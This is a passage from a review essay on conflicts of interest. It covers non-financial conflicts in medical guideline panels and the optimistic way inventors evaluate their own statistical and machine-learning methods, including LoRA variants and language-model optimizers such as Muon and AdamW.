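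They also argue that money and other motives are hard to separate. Drug companies recruit influential doctors by paying them fees and by treating them as leading experts. In the 2018 debate, Wiersma and colleagues suggest that $1,000 or a free flight means less to a well-paid doctor than the status of being asked. *Beyond Money*, a paper on doctors who refuse to provide treatments on grounds of conscience, similarly argues that a doctor who acts on moral beliefs may gain standing among colleagues who share them. However, the example of the influential doctor does not settle whether beliefs should count as conflicts of interest. The company supplies both the fee and the status, so a rule against such relationships would remove both without mentioning beliefs.

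Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth argue that non-financial motives do harm, citing the Tuskegee study, in which researchers observed untreated syphilis in African-American men, and the effect of Christian beliefs about embryos on US funding for stem-cell research. Both cases show that people can do far-reaching things without a company's money, but they are weaker evidence for conflict-of-interest rules. A declaration of scientific curiosity would not have protected the men in Tuskegee, and the three ethicists recommend independent review and a voice for the community. The stem-cell dispute was partly about whether it is wrong to destroy an embryo. Data cannot answer that question, so a religious view about it is a position in the debate, not simply a source of error.

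Their most practical argument is that an interest can be managed without excluding anyone. Suppose a member of a drug subsidy committee has the disease that a new drug treats. She could tell the committee, which could then discuss the matter, limit her vote or ask her to step aside. In 2017 the three ethicists called the fear of unfair exclusion empirically unfounded, which was too strong because Bero and Grundy had already cited the FDA exclusions. A year later, Wiersma and colleagues acknowledged in the *BMJ* debate that the FDA's approach might shut out people with safety concerns while admitting others with important financial conflicts.

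Most people who write about the subject take the broad view. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (2025) found 206 relevant publications, of which 198 accepted that non-financial interests can be conflicts and seven rejected the idea. But 45 per cent of the publications were editorials, letters and other opinion pieces, and people who doubt that a concept is useful have less reason to write about it, so the count is not evidence that the broad view is right. There was much less agreement about what to do. Of the 198, 150 said such conflicts needed managing, and 83 of those called for more than disclosure.

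### How people use the term

In *Conflict of interest as ethical shorthand* (2020), Grundy, Mayes and colleagues examined what people mean by a "non-financial conflict of interest". They analysed 99 articles and 20 policies and interviewed 16 people, including journal editors, guideline developers and committee chairs. They found four underlying concerns: strong beliefs, views formed in advance, professional experience, and relationships.

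People applied the label "conflict of interest" to very different things. In an editorial about animal research, a *BMJ* editor had once disclosed his grief over the death of his pet rabbit. Another editor described people who cited "we don't get on" as a reviewer's conflict. An anonymous interviewee, who was either a committee chair or a member, complained of "gangs" of frequent collaborators who voted together. Someone else blamed a disputed blood-pressure guideline on the specialists who wrote it, then added that public health experts had their own biases, which left nobody without a conflict.

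Some of the interests labelled non-financial were in fact financial, such as employment, gifts from industry and income from a treatment the researcher had invented. The label may make them look less serious than they are. Other complaints, such as the one about specialists, were about who sat on the panel. Adding a family doctor would address that more directly than a disclosure form.

Several interviewees said committees had excluded them or their colleagues for criticising industry or professional bodies, even when they had published data to support the criticism. These accounts fit the FDA analysis, but they come from a small sample that the team chose for its range of opinions, so they do not show how often this happens. Bero and Grundy worked on the study four years after they had argued against the label, and its recommendations match their earlier ones.

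### Four points of disagreement

#### Whether belief is separable from expertise

People who know a subject well usually have opinions about it. *Intellectual conflicts of interest among cardiology and pulmonology clinical practice guidelines* (Brems, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) measured how often guideline authors had an intellectual conflict, defined as one arising from academic work that may attach someone to a point of view. Authors had a conflict if they had written a study that the guideline reviewed, an editorial about one of its recommendations, or an earlier guideline on the topic. Of 737 authors across 39 heart and lung guidelines, 473 (64 per cent) had at least one such conflict.

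| Author's role | Number of authors | Share with an intellectual conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the guideline's field | 523 | 71% |
| Other physician | 85 | 47% |
| Other health professional | 66 | 52% |
| Methodologist | 42 | 14% |
| Not a health professional | 21 | 14% |

By this measure, mostly the same things qualify a specialist for the panel and give her a conflict of interest. Methodologists, who specialise in weighing evidence, mostly have no such ties, but they may not know which side effects matter most to a patient with heart failure.

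The two sides also use "belief" to mean more than one thing. A cardiologist may think a treatment works because she has read the trials. That is a view on the question the panel has to answer, and it may be correct. If she has also spent ten years recommending the treatment in lectures, a contrary finding would embarrass her, and her wish to avoid embarrassment is a secondary interest in the Institute of Medicine's sense. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth have a stronger case for calling that wish a conflict of interest than for calling the view one, but an outsider will find it hard to tell how much each affects her vote.

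#### Whether anyone can measure it

Investigators can check a payment against company records or the US Open Payments database, but no such record exists for beliefs. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth reply that the size of a payment is also a poor measure of influence, because small gifts can affect decisions, and a statement that a doctor "receives funding" does not show whether the money went to her or her department.

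Organisations that regulate beliefs often judge them by past publications or public statements. This can penalise someone for having read the evidence correctly, and attempts to infer psychotherapy researchers' allegiances from their papers have the same problem. The alternative is to ask people directly. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, tells members to disclose strongly held beliefs that would make it difficult to work on a topic. Grundy and colleagues describe a member who declared such beliefs about prostate cancer, along with publications and grants on the subject, and took no part in that work. The public disclosure did not reveal what the beliefs were, so readers could not tell which way they might have biased the result.

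Bero and Grundy's claim that the direction of bias from beliefs is unpredictable seems too broad. The direction of bias from a payment is also unpredictable until the reader knows who paid. Results favoured olanzapine when Lilly paid and risperidone when Janssen did. A reader who knows which therapy an investigator prefers can predict the direction of any bias just as well.

#### Whether a person can give it up

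Both sides agree that people can end a financial relationship but cannot discard their convictions on request. Bero and Grundy conclude that convictions are not conflicts of interest. This follows from their first test, which counts an interest as a conflict only if it can be removed, so it does not show that convictions are harmless. Convictions can do harm in extreme cases. Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues describe William McBride, the Australian obstetrician who had discovered that thalidomide causes birth defects. He became convinced that another drug, Debendox, also caused them, and he falsified data to prove it.

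Financial ties are also common, even if they are avoidable. According to Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues, 57 per cent of US physicians received at least one industry payment between 2013 and 2022, as did 74 per cent of haematologists and oncologists. Organisers could form a panel of cancer specialists who had received no payments, but they would have to choose from about a quarter of the field.

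#### What disclosure costs in privacy

Unlike a declaration of shares, a declaration of belief or personal experience may reveal a person's religion, politics or illness, and could expose them to discrimination. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth would require such declarations only when they are relevant to the decision and restrict who can read them.

Grundy and colleagues object that the burden of disclosure would fall unevenly. One proposal would have nutrition researchers disclose diets they follow strictly, but every researcher eats according to some habit or culture. A vegan would have to declare her diet, while a colleague who ate a typical local diet would appear neutral.

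One possible compromise, drawn from a dispute over male circumcision in the Danish medical journal *Ugeskrift for Læger*, is for an author to state that he supports circumcision as a parental right without naming his religion. This tells readers what they need to judge the article and keeps the rest private. It would work less well for illness, where the personal experience may itself be the interest to disclose.

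### A guideline that restricted intellectual conflicts

The American College of Chest Physicians applied the broad view in its 2012 guideline on preventing and treating blood clots. Gordon Guyatt, a professor at McMaster University in Canada, was a leading advocate of the policy. In a 2012 post on the medical blog KevinMD, Laupacis and Born report his view that intellectual conflicts are "completely ubiquitous" and that scientists become very attached to their ideas.

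Science Codex's *Conflict of interest in the development of clinical guidelines* describes the policy's three parts. The college gave intellectual and financial conflicts equal weight, with explicit criteria for both. It put a methodologist without important conflicts in charge of each chapter. Experts with important conflicts could help collect and interpret the evidence but could not decide on the recommendations related to those conflicts. Critics objected that only these experts understood the finer points of the research and the diseases.

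The restrictions applied to each recommendation separately, so a panellist could be barred from voting on one drug but not another. *Considering intellectual, in addition to financial, conflicts of interest proved important* (Akl, El-Hachem and colleagues, 2014) analysed 4,030 disclosures by 102 panellists about 431 recommendations. Under the policy, panellists lost their vote for primary conflicts but not for secondary ones. For the typical recommendation, nobody on the panel had a primary conflict, whether financial or intellectual. Intellectual conflicts in Guyatt's sense may be everywhere, but relatively few met the policy's narrow definition.

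For 63 of the 431 recommendations (15 per cent), at least one panellist had a primary intellectual conflict and no primary financial one. A rule that covered only money would have let those panellists vote, but this does not mean that 15 per cent of the recommendations would have been biased.

The college went further with the first author of the previous edition's guidance on clot prevention, restricting his involvement because of both financial and intellectual conflicts. According to *Venous thromboembolism prophylaxis may cause more harm than benefit*, he had disclosed grants, consulting fees or speaking fees from many drug companies, several of which made anticoagulants. His case is a poor test of whether beliefs alone justify exclusion, because the payments would have been reason enough. Three months after the new guideline appeared, however, a Canadian guide to clot prevention was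 published with him as first author and partial funding from Pfizer. The same paper, which is strongly critical of current practice, argues that this guide exaggerated the benefit of the drugs.

#### Whether panellists obeyed the voting ban

The panellists met in Atlanta in February 2011 to settle nine disputed recommendations out of 628. The organisers told them repeatedly and forcefully not to vote where they had a primary conflict, but the ballot was anonymous. Neumann, Akl and colleagues (2013), in *Low anonymous voting compliance with the novel policy for managing conflicts*, surveyed those present and checked their public declarations. In eight of the nine votes, between 6 and 39 per cent of the panellists had a conflict. In one of those eight, all 14 panellists with a conflict abstained. In the other seven, the share who abstained ranged from one in 19 to one in three.

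To test whether ineligible votes could have changed the results, Neumann and colleagues assumed that all of them had gone to the winning side. For example, if a recommendation passed by 24 votes to 16 and ten voters should have abstained, subtracting all ten from the majority leaves 14 votes to 16, and the recommendation fails. On this assumption, ineligible votes could have changed two of the eight results. One was about compression devices plus aspirin as an alternative to heparin injections after orthopaedic surgery, and the other was about the choice between two types of anticoagulant for treating clots. The assumption is a worst case, since some of those who broke the rule probably voted with the minority.

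In later interviews, six of ten clinical experts viewed the policy more favourably than they had before taking part, while four remained sceptical, especially about giving intellectual conflicts so much weight. The methodologists were more positive. Since few people obeyed the voting ban, and most recommendations never came to a vote at the conference, the policy probably had more effect through the methodologists who led the chapters than through the ban.

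Agoritsas and colleagues (2017), in *Guideline conflict of interest management and methodology heavily impacts on the strength of recommendations*, compared the guideline with its predecessor and attributed changes in the strength of recommendations to both conflict management and methodology. Because the college changed both at once, the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from restricting people with conflicts, let alone those with purely intellectual conflicts.

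Other panels have copied parts of the policy. Brems and colleagues found that 19 of 25 lung guidelines from 2018 and 2019 included a methodologist, but none of the 14 heart guidelines did. None of the 39 guidelines reported that anyone had stepped aside because of an intellectual conflict. The *Saudi Critical Care Society clinical practice guidelines* on preventing clots after injury did adopt a voting ban, but only for panellists who had led research directly relevant to the recommendation under vote. People with direct financial conflicts could not join the panel at all.

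### Whether specialty and authorship predict recommendations

The case for such restrictions would be stronger if people's specialties and earlier papers reliably predicted what they recommend. Norris and colleagues (2012), in *Author's specialty and conflicts of interest contribute to conflicting guidelines for screening mammography*, examined 12 guidelines on breast screening for women in their forties. All five with a radiologist author recommended routine screening, compared with three of the seven without one. Norris and colleagues warned that an organiser might be able to choose a panel that made a particular recommendation more likely.

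Twelve guidelines is a small sample. Even if radiologists had no influence, there would be about a 7 per cent chance that all five of their guidelines were among the eight that recommended screening. An organisation that already favours screening may also be more likely to invite radiologists. And radiologists earn money from mammograms, so any influence they had could come from that income rather than their professional outlook.

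Researchers may also put too much trust in findings that agree with their own. Panagiotou and Ioannidis (2012) asked people to interpret a meta-analysis of studies with conflicting results. Researchers whose own studies in the meta-analysis had significant results were more likely than methodologists to believe there was a strong association. This looks like attachment to one's own work, although these researchers may also have known something about the studies that the methodologists did not.

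Brems and colleagues recorded whether guideline authors had previously written editorials for or against the guideline's recommendations. In the median guideline, 20 per cent of the authors had written in favour and none had written against. If the evidence was clear, however, most informed people would have agreed with the recommendations anyway. Brems and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much intellectual conflicts bias recommendations.

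Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues open their 2026 review with a dispute between cardiologists and heart surgeons. The EXCEL trial compared stents, which cardiologists insert through a blood vessel, with bypass surgery in patients with disease of the heart's left main artery. After five years the two groups did not differ on the main outcome, a combination of death, stroke and heart attack, but more patients had died in the stent group. The manuscript played down these deaths, and the chair of the trial's surgical committee resigned while it was under submission. The European association of heart surgeons later withdrew from a joint guideline with the cardiologists.

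The Danish team uses the case to illustrate specialty interests, but the case also involved financial interests. Abbott Vascular, which made the stents, sponsored the trial and employed some of the authors, and other authors had financial ties to the company. A cardiologist's faith in stents and a manufacturer's interest in selling them would have pushed the manuscript in the same direction. The case therefore supports the argument that the two kinds of interest are entangled, but it cannot show the effect of the specialty interest alone.

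The evidence on financial conflicts is better than the evidence on non-financial interests, though incomplete. A Cochrane review of 21 studies concluded that authors with financial conflicts were more likely to make favourable recommendations in guidelines, committee reports and opinion pieces, though the size of the effect was somewhat uncertain. Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues report that studies of the effect of non-financial interests are few, observational, of uneven quality and rarely replicated by other researchers. This difference supports Bero and Grundy's view that institutions should deal with money first, but it does not show that beliefs have less influence, because researchers have studied that influence much less often.

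### How doctors react to a disclosed interest

Disclosure helps readers only if they adjust their trust by a sensible amount. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) tested this with 269 American internists, who read summaries of invented trials of invented drugs. The team randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named the publicly funded National Institutes of Health, or mentioned no funder.

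The internists were more willing to prescribe drugs tested in rigorous trials, but their odds of being willing to prescribe were 0.52 times as high after a company-funded trial as after a publicly funded one. If 60 per cent would prescribe a drug after a publicly funded trial, that ratio implies about 44 per cent would after an otherwise identical company-funded trial. The reduction was similar for rigorous and weak trials.

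Doctors have reason to be somewhat skeptical of even a rigorous company trial, because a summary may not reveal that the comparison drug was weak or that other trials went unpublished. But if they are equally skeptical of every company trial, they will trust the best ones too little, and companies will have less reason to run rigorous trials. The experiment did not test non-financial disclosures. Doctors might ignore a note that an investigator had long championed a treatment, or they might distrust her work more than it deserves. Such a note would also be harder to interpret than a financial disclosure, since she may have championed the treatment because it works.

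### Current rules

Medical journals focus far more on financial interests than on non-financial ones. Studies published between 2016 and 2021 found that only about half of journals required authors to disclose non-financial interests, according to Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues. The standard form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has 12 items on financial interests and one for any "other financial or non-financial interests", with no indication of what belongs there. In a sample of 200 clinical trials, 57 per cent of the reports disclosed a financial interest and 4 per cent a non-financial one. Authors may have had fewer non-financial interests to report, or they may not have realised that the form covered them.

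An undeclared affiliation can contribute to a retraction. In 2024 the publisher Sage withdrew three articles on abortion whose authors had links to anti-abortion organisations but had declared no conflicts. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* reports that a new review of the articles also found faulty assumptions, analytical errors and misleading presentation of data. Those flaws were reason to distrust the articles whatever their authors believed, but declaring the links might have led the original reviewers to look harder for them.

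The same literature review describes a proposal that authors declare a belief only if it is relevant to the topic, could make a substantial difference and is unlikely to change. A religious objection to assisted dying might meet all three conditions in a paper on that subject, but would not need to be declared in a paper on asthma. Some organisations never ask about religious beliefs or personal experience of illness.

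Most journals and funders require peer reviewers with a conflict of interest to step aside. Some journals bar their own editors from submitting papers, while others allow it if a different editor handles the paper. Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues also mention adding a second reviewer from a different school of thought, which is close to what Bero and Grundy recommend for panels.

Cochrane lets a researcher who co-wrote a trial help write a review that might include it, but she cannot decide whether the trial qualifies, extract its data, judge its risk of bias or grade the certainty of its evidence. Like the chest physicians' policy, this rule keeps the expert involved but limits her role. It should be easier to enforce, because co-authors can see who extracted a trial's data, whereas nobody in Atlanta could see who had cast an anonymous vote. It also doesn't require asking what the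 researcher believes, since authorship is public.

Advisory bodies differ in when they address possible conflicts of interest. The Preventive Services Task Force deals with members' beliefs topic by topic. The American College of Chest Physicians (CHEST) now screens people earlier. Under its policy for new guidelines, staff send the proposed chair's disclosures for review before the college formally approves the topic. Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues want the journal editors' committee to list on its form which non-financial interests authors should declare, and want journals to specify which of those interests require someone to step aside.

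## New data-analysis and machine-learning methods tested by their inventors

People who invent a method for analysing data or training a computer model are usually the first to test it. Their paper compares the new method with older ones and nearly always reports that the new one does better. These tests involve no patients, and anyone with the code and data can rerun them with a different comparison method, dataset or setting. The source of an inventor's advantage is therefore easier to find than in medicine.

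### How an honest inventor gets a flattering result

*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways in which researchers can favour their own method in a paper. They may mainly report the datasets and measures on which it does well, or set it up with care but run the older methods less skilfully. They may also develop several variants and publish only the best, in which case part of its lead is luck. If ten variants are all exactly as good as the old method, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the ten will score about 1.5 points above the old method on average.

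Programming errors can have a similar effect. If the new method gives a terrible result on one dataset, its inventors will probably look for a bug, but they may accept the same result from an older method. The bugs they fix are real, but they have only looked for them in the new method.

#### An example of unequal tuning

Most methods have settings that the user must choose. The learning rate is an important setting in machine learning and controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. If it is too low, the model learns too little, and if it is too high, the steps overshoot. The best rate differs from one method to another.

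*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) studied LoRA, which adapts a language model to a task by training only a small set of added parameters. Other researchers have proposed many variants, including PiSSA, which starts the added parameters from different values. The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems that a small model, Gemma-3-1B, answered correctly after training with each method.

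| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00011 | 15.7 | 19.5 | PiSSA by 3.9 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 | PiSSA by 3.1 |
| 0.00036 | 19.7 | 20.6 | PiSSA by 0.9 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 19.1 | LoRA by 1.4 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 15.5 | LoRA by 4.3 |
| Each method's best rate | 20.5 | 20.7 | PiSSA by 0.2 |

A team that tuned PiSSA's learning rate, settled on 0.0002 and then ran LoRA at the same rate would report that PiSSA led by 3.1 points, while a team that tuned LoRA first and used its rate for PiSSA would report that LoRA was ahead. Using the same rate for both favours whichever method the team tuned, even though it looks fair. When each method runs at its own best rate, they differ by 0.2 points, which is less than the usual variation between repeated runs.

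Lee and colleagues also suggest why the best learning rates differ. In theory, the best rate is roughly inversely proportional to the curvature of the error around the starting point. On another small model, they found that the curvature at PiSSA's starting point was about ten times that at LoRA's, and PiSSA's best learning rate was about a tenth of LoRA's.

Lee and colleagues examined 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. Inventors had claimed improvements of about 10 per cent for PiSSA and 37 per cent for another variant, DoRA, and a third team claimed a further 40 per cent over DoRA. When Lee and colleagues tuned nine variants and plain LoRA separately on one model and task, all ten scored within 0.84 percentage points of one another. They also tested four of the variants on larger models, though none above 13 billion parameters, and found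 gaps of up to 1.8 points. They mention a variant outside their sample whose inventors had reported a gain of about 2 per cent after a thorough search of learning rates.

### The same pairs of methods in later papers

Buchka and colleagues measured the inventor's advantage for methods that clean up raw data from a widely used chip. The chip measures methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, at about 450,000 sites. Researchers have proposed dozens of these cleanup methods, and the team looked for pairs that had been compared at least twice, first in the paper that introduced the newer method and later in a paper by people who had developed neither. The team calls the later test a neutral comparison. The people who ran it may be promoting a third method, but they have no obvious stake in which of the two does better.

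The team found 19 such pairs. The newer method won 18 of the 19 comparisons (94.7 per cent) in the papers that introduced it. In 77 neutral comparisons of the same pairs, it won 64.3 per cent, with ties counted as half a win.

New methods outperformed older ones in about 95 per cent of their inventors' comparisons, but in only about 64 per cent of neutral comparisons. Scientific progress can't explain the difference, because both figures describe the same pairs of methods. If new methods were on average no better than old ones, they would outperform them in about 50 per cent of neutral comparisons. Since the neutral figure is higher than that, Buchka and colleagues infer that the field had made real progress and that inventors had exaggerated it.

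Even the neutral figure may overstate how well new methods perform. A pair of methods could enter the sample only if somebody later tested both again, and researchers are less likely to retest a method that nobody found useful.

Many papers contained several analyses. When Buchka and colleagues counted these individually, the newer method performed better in 83 per cent of the inventors' analyses and 61 per cent of the neutral ones. Inventors therefore reported that their own method performed worse in about one analysis in six, even though almost all of them ranked it higher overall.

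The survey was meant as an illustration, and the team did not search the literature systematically. The person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral and expected inventors to be optimistic. The survey recorded only which method won, so a tiny lead counted as much as a large one.

### Testing each method on the other team's terms

Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, investigated why new methods do worse in later tests. They chose two tasks and two recent methods for each. They reran each method's original test, then evaluated the method using the datasets, competing methods and measures of success chosen by the inventors of the other method for the same task.

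The first task was to sort cancer patients into subtypes using several kinds of molecular data. The second was to find genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples.

| Method | Task | On its inventors' design | On the other team's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Cancer subtypes | Clearly the best of four methods | No longer ahead, and near the bottom on some measures |
| NEMO | Cancer subtypes | Best or joint best on two of four measures | Still the best |
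| SFMEB | Gene activity | First in 13 of 15 settings | Last in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg | Gene activity | Good in most settings, with some failures | Last in 10 of 15 settings |

When Nießl and colleagues swapped the datasets, competing methods and measures one at a time, the datasets made the most difference. This was surprising for the cancer methods, because both teams of inventors had used the same types of data from the same public archive. PINSPlus had found subtypes with significantly different survival in nine of the ten cancers that both teams studied. On the NEMO team's versions of those ten datasets, it was among the worst methods on survival. Nießl and colleagues attribute this mainly to how each team had prepared the data. For breast cancer, for example, NEMO's inventors kept the 5,000 methylation measurements that varied most between patients, while PINSPlus's inventors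 used more than 360,000.

These results are compatible with bias. Inventors may choose or prepare data in ways that suit their method, or keep adjusting the method until it suits the data. NEMO was the method that held up, and its inventors had less freedom to choose or prepare data to suit it because they had reused the design of a benchmark they had already published, though a single method is limited evidence.

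Skill may also have mattered, because Nießl and colleagues were not experts in any of the four methods. They chose the settings before seeing any results, to avoid favouring one side, and the inventors might have chosen better ones. The same difficulty arises when outsiders evaluate a developer's crime-prevention programme.

The methods may also have been intended for somewhat different uses. SFMEB's main advantage is that it does not need normalisation, an error-prone step that puts samples on a common scale, but the other team's data did not test this. Some of the data from SFMEB's inventors had only one sample per group, and the inventors of MBCdeg had never stated that their method could handle this. A method can do badly outside its intended uses even if its inventors accurately described how it performs within them. With only four methods, Nießl and colleagues could not work out how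 much each of these causes contributed.

They also found a mistake in the SFMEB paper that had worked against the method's inventors. A default option in a software package had inverted some accuracy scores, which made competing methods look better. With the scores corrected, SFMEB outperformed those methods by more than its inventors had claimed.

Both this team and Buchka's included Anne-Laure Boulesteix, who had published a plea for neutral comparisons in 2013, so both measurements of the inventor's advantage involved a researcher who had already taken a public position on the issue.

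### Recommender systems and other early warnings

Machine-learning researchers have known about this problem for years. Lee and colleagues describe an older study which found that two improvements to the LSTM, a type of neural network, came from more careful tuning rather than the new designs. They also list re-evaluations in other areas, including metric learning, which trains a model to place similar items close together.

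A well-known 2019 study of recommender systems, which suggest products or songs to users, found that a traditional algorithm beat a recent neural network in almost all the cases it covered. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, checked whether the field had improved since then. They selected 13 recent papers from leading conferences and journals that proposed models that try to infer what a user wants to do, and got the code from five of them to run. Each of the five models lost to at least one traditional method that the team had tuned.

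The inventors had often tuned rival methods poorly. Two of the papers fixed the embedding size, the number of values used to represent each user or item, at 64 for most or all of the methods they compared. One of them did so "for a fair comparison", although the best size differs between methods. In one of that paper's datasets, some of the test data had also leaked into the training data for 17,290 of 23,566 users.

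Shehzad and colleagues gave each traditional method 35 to 50 attempts at finding good settings, but generally ran the new models at the settings their inventors had reported as best. That is fair if the inventors had tuned their own models well, which they had every reason to do. But one model, run at its inventors' settings, scored much lower than its paper had reported until the team switched to settings from another group's search. Even then, a simple traditional method beat it on all three datasets.

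### Faster ways to train language models

The largest recent dispute of this kind concerns optimizers, the rules for changing a model's parameters at each step of training. AdamW has long been the standard choice for language models. Inventors of newer optimizers have often claimed that theirs are 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, where "twice as fast" means reaching the same accuracy with half as much training. Such a speedup could save a great deal of money if it held for the largest models.

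Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer separately, starting from settings close to those in its original paper. They varied one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly improved the result, and stopped when no further change helped. For larger models, they repeated the search only for settings whose best value depended on model size, and at 1.2 billion parameters they mostly predicted the best values from the smaller models.

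| Optimizer | Speed-up claimed by its proponents | Speed-up over tuned AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2× | Not significant below 0.5 billion parameters |
| MARS | 2× | Below 1.2× on average |
| Cautious | 2× | Below 1.2× on average |
| Muon | 1.3× at first, 2× in a later paper | About 1.3× in small models, 1.1× at 1.2 billion |
| Soap | 1.4× | 1.2× to 1.3× in small models, 1.1× at 1.2 billion |

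Much of the shrinkage came from better tuning of AdamW. Many papers had used a learning rate from the recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Wen and colleagues found that changing this one setting made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. An inventor who tuned only the new optimizer could therefore have reported a twofold gain even if it was no faster than a well-tuned AdamW.

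Some of the inventors had tuned AdamW. Sophia's inventors tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data, which made higher rates unstable. The first version of the MARS paper reported that a higher learning rate greatly improved AdamW. Soap's inventors searched for AdamW's best settings separately, and their claim was close to what Wen and colleagues measured.

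The timing of comparisons also affected the results, because researchers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and one optimizer can overtake another as the rate falls. The later paper on Muon, from the team behind the Kimi models, made some of its comparisons before the rate had finished falling, which Wen and colleagues think may have favoured Muon. The paper also used a low learning rate for AdamW.

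#### Whether the gains shrink in larger models

Wen and colleagues concluded that Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow, and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They derived rules for how settings should change with model size, and found that Muon, Soap and a related optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly disappeared when they scaled the settings incorrectly, so poor tuning can hide a real gain as well as create a false one.

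Small errors matter because accuracy improves very slowly with computation. Researchers measure accuracy by the "loss", which is lower when a model predicts text better. Qiu and colleagues cite an estimate that loss is proportional to computation raised to the power of −0.05. A 2 per cent difference in loss then corresponds to about a 2 / 0.05 = 40 per cent difference in computation.

In the largest training run that Wen and colleagues reported, the loss was 2.752 with AdamW and 2.748 with Muon, a gap of only 0.004. They had accepted their predicted settings for AdamW because, in a shorter run of the same model, these gave a loss within 0.003 of the best they could find. If Muon's settings raised its loss by that much, they could have hidden a good part of its lead. But Qiu and colleagues also had an interest in the result, because it makes their own scaling rules look important.

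Later evidence from much larger models favours Muon and SOAP. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, a study from the chip company NVIDIA, found that both consistently beat AdamW on models with up to 72 billion parameters. The advantage was clearest when each training step used a very large batch of text, where AdamW's performance deteriorated. The team matched the optimizers' learning rates by a rule instead of fully tuning each one, so AdamW may not have had its best rate. Muon may not have had its best rate either, since Qiu and colleagues argue that this kind of rule is wrong for Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several large models trained with Muon, including Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. Their developers paid for the training, so their choice of Muon suggests that they expected a real benefit, but these models do not provide a controlled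 comparison with other optimizers.

#### When the testers become inventors

Several members of the team that tested the optimizers in 2025 have since proposed their own method, Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each block of parameters constant during training. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) report that Muon with Hyperball is 20 to 30 per cent faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 10 per cent for ordinary Muon.

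Hyperball's inventors took the baseline for one of their main comparisons from the 2025 study. This is a safeguard because they had tuned that baseline before they had a method to promote. Their largest comparison, on a model with 8 billion parameters, is weaker evidence because they chose the settings for both runs by hand. Their results on a public benchmark are also less striking. Hyperball reduced AdamW's training steps from 5,625 to 4,875, but Muon needed 3,325 steps with or without it. Independent tests would show whether the larger gain can be reproduced.

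### Shared budgets and neutral benchmarks

One remedy is to give every method the same number of attempts at finding good settings. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tried 23 combinations of settings for the optimizer AdamW and 23 for the optimizer Muon on each of four small tasks, two with language and two with images. They fixed all their choices before looking at the test data. Muon did better than AdamW in all 20 test comparisons when both had the same amount of training data.

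When both ran for the same time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW did better on language during training, by 3 to 7 per cent. Each Muon step takes longer to compute, and in these experiments the optimizer's own calculations took up more than half of Muon's training time. This extra time depends on the software and model size. Wen and colleagues, who compared optimizers mainly by the amount of data, cite work in which the extra computation stays below 10 per cent.

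Giving each method the same number of attempts does not make a comparison completely neutral. Akhtar and colleagues calculated how much worse each optimizer would do, on average, if a user could try only some of the 23 combinations.

| Combinations tried | Average shortfall, AdamW | Average shortfall, Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

A small budget therefore favours AdamW, which is less sensitive to its settings. A small-budget test may be the fairest for a user who can make only one or two attempts, but it understates how well Muon can perform for a company that can search thoroughly. The shortfalls also depend on which combinations Akhtar and colleagues included.

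Neutral testers still have to decide what to measure. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared models after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use. When the initial training used enough data, the models trained with AdamW did better than those trained with Muon. A study that tested the models only before fine-tuning would have missed this.

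Neutral studies can also disagree with each other. Another team published a comparison of optimizers at about the same time as Wen and colleagues and found that MARS beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to batch size. The other team apparently used only a few processors, which suit small batches, while Wen and colleagues had 128 chips. Each result may be right for people with similar equipment.

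AlgoPerf, a public benchmark and competition for training methods, sets the hardware and tuning rules in advance. It covers several tasks and measures the time each method takes to reach a target. Some of the newer optimizers still outperform AdamW under these common rules.

Nießl and colleagues tested inventors' methods on study designs from other researchers. They recommend that inventors do the same by finishing a method and then running it once on the design of an earlier study by other people. The organisers of a comparison can also ask each inventor to set up their own method, which removes differences in skill. But ordinary users may not get the same results, as with a developer's programme.

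These checks require working code, which many papers still do not provide, and researchers willing to spend months on a study that introduces no new method. Buchka and colleagues want journals to treat such studies as valuable contributions, and to accept papers on new methods that report where the method performs worse than its competitors.

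## AI companies' benchmark scores for their own models

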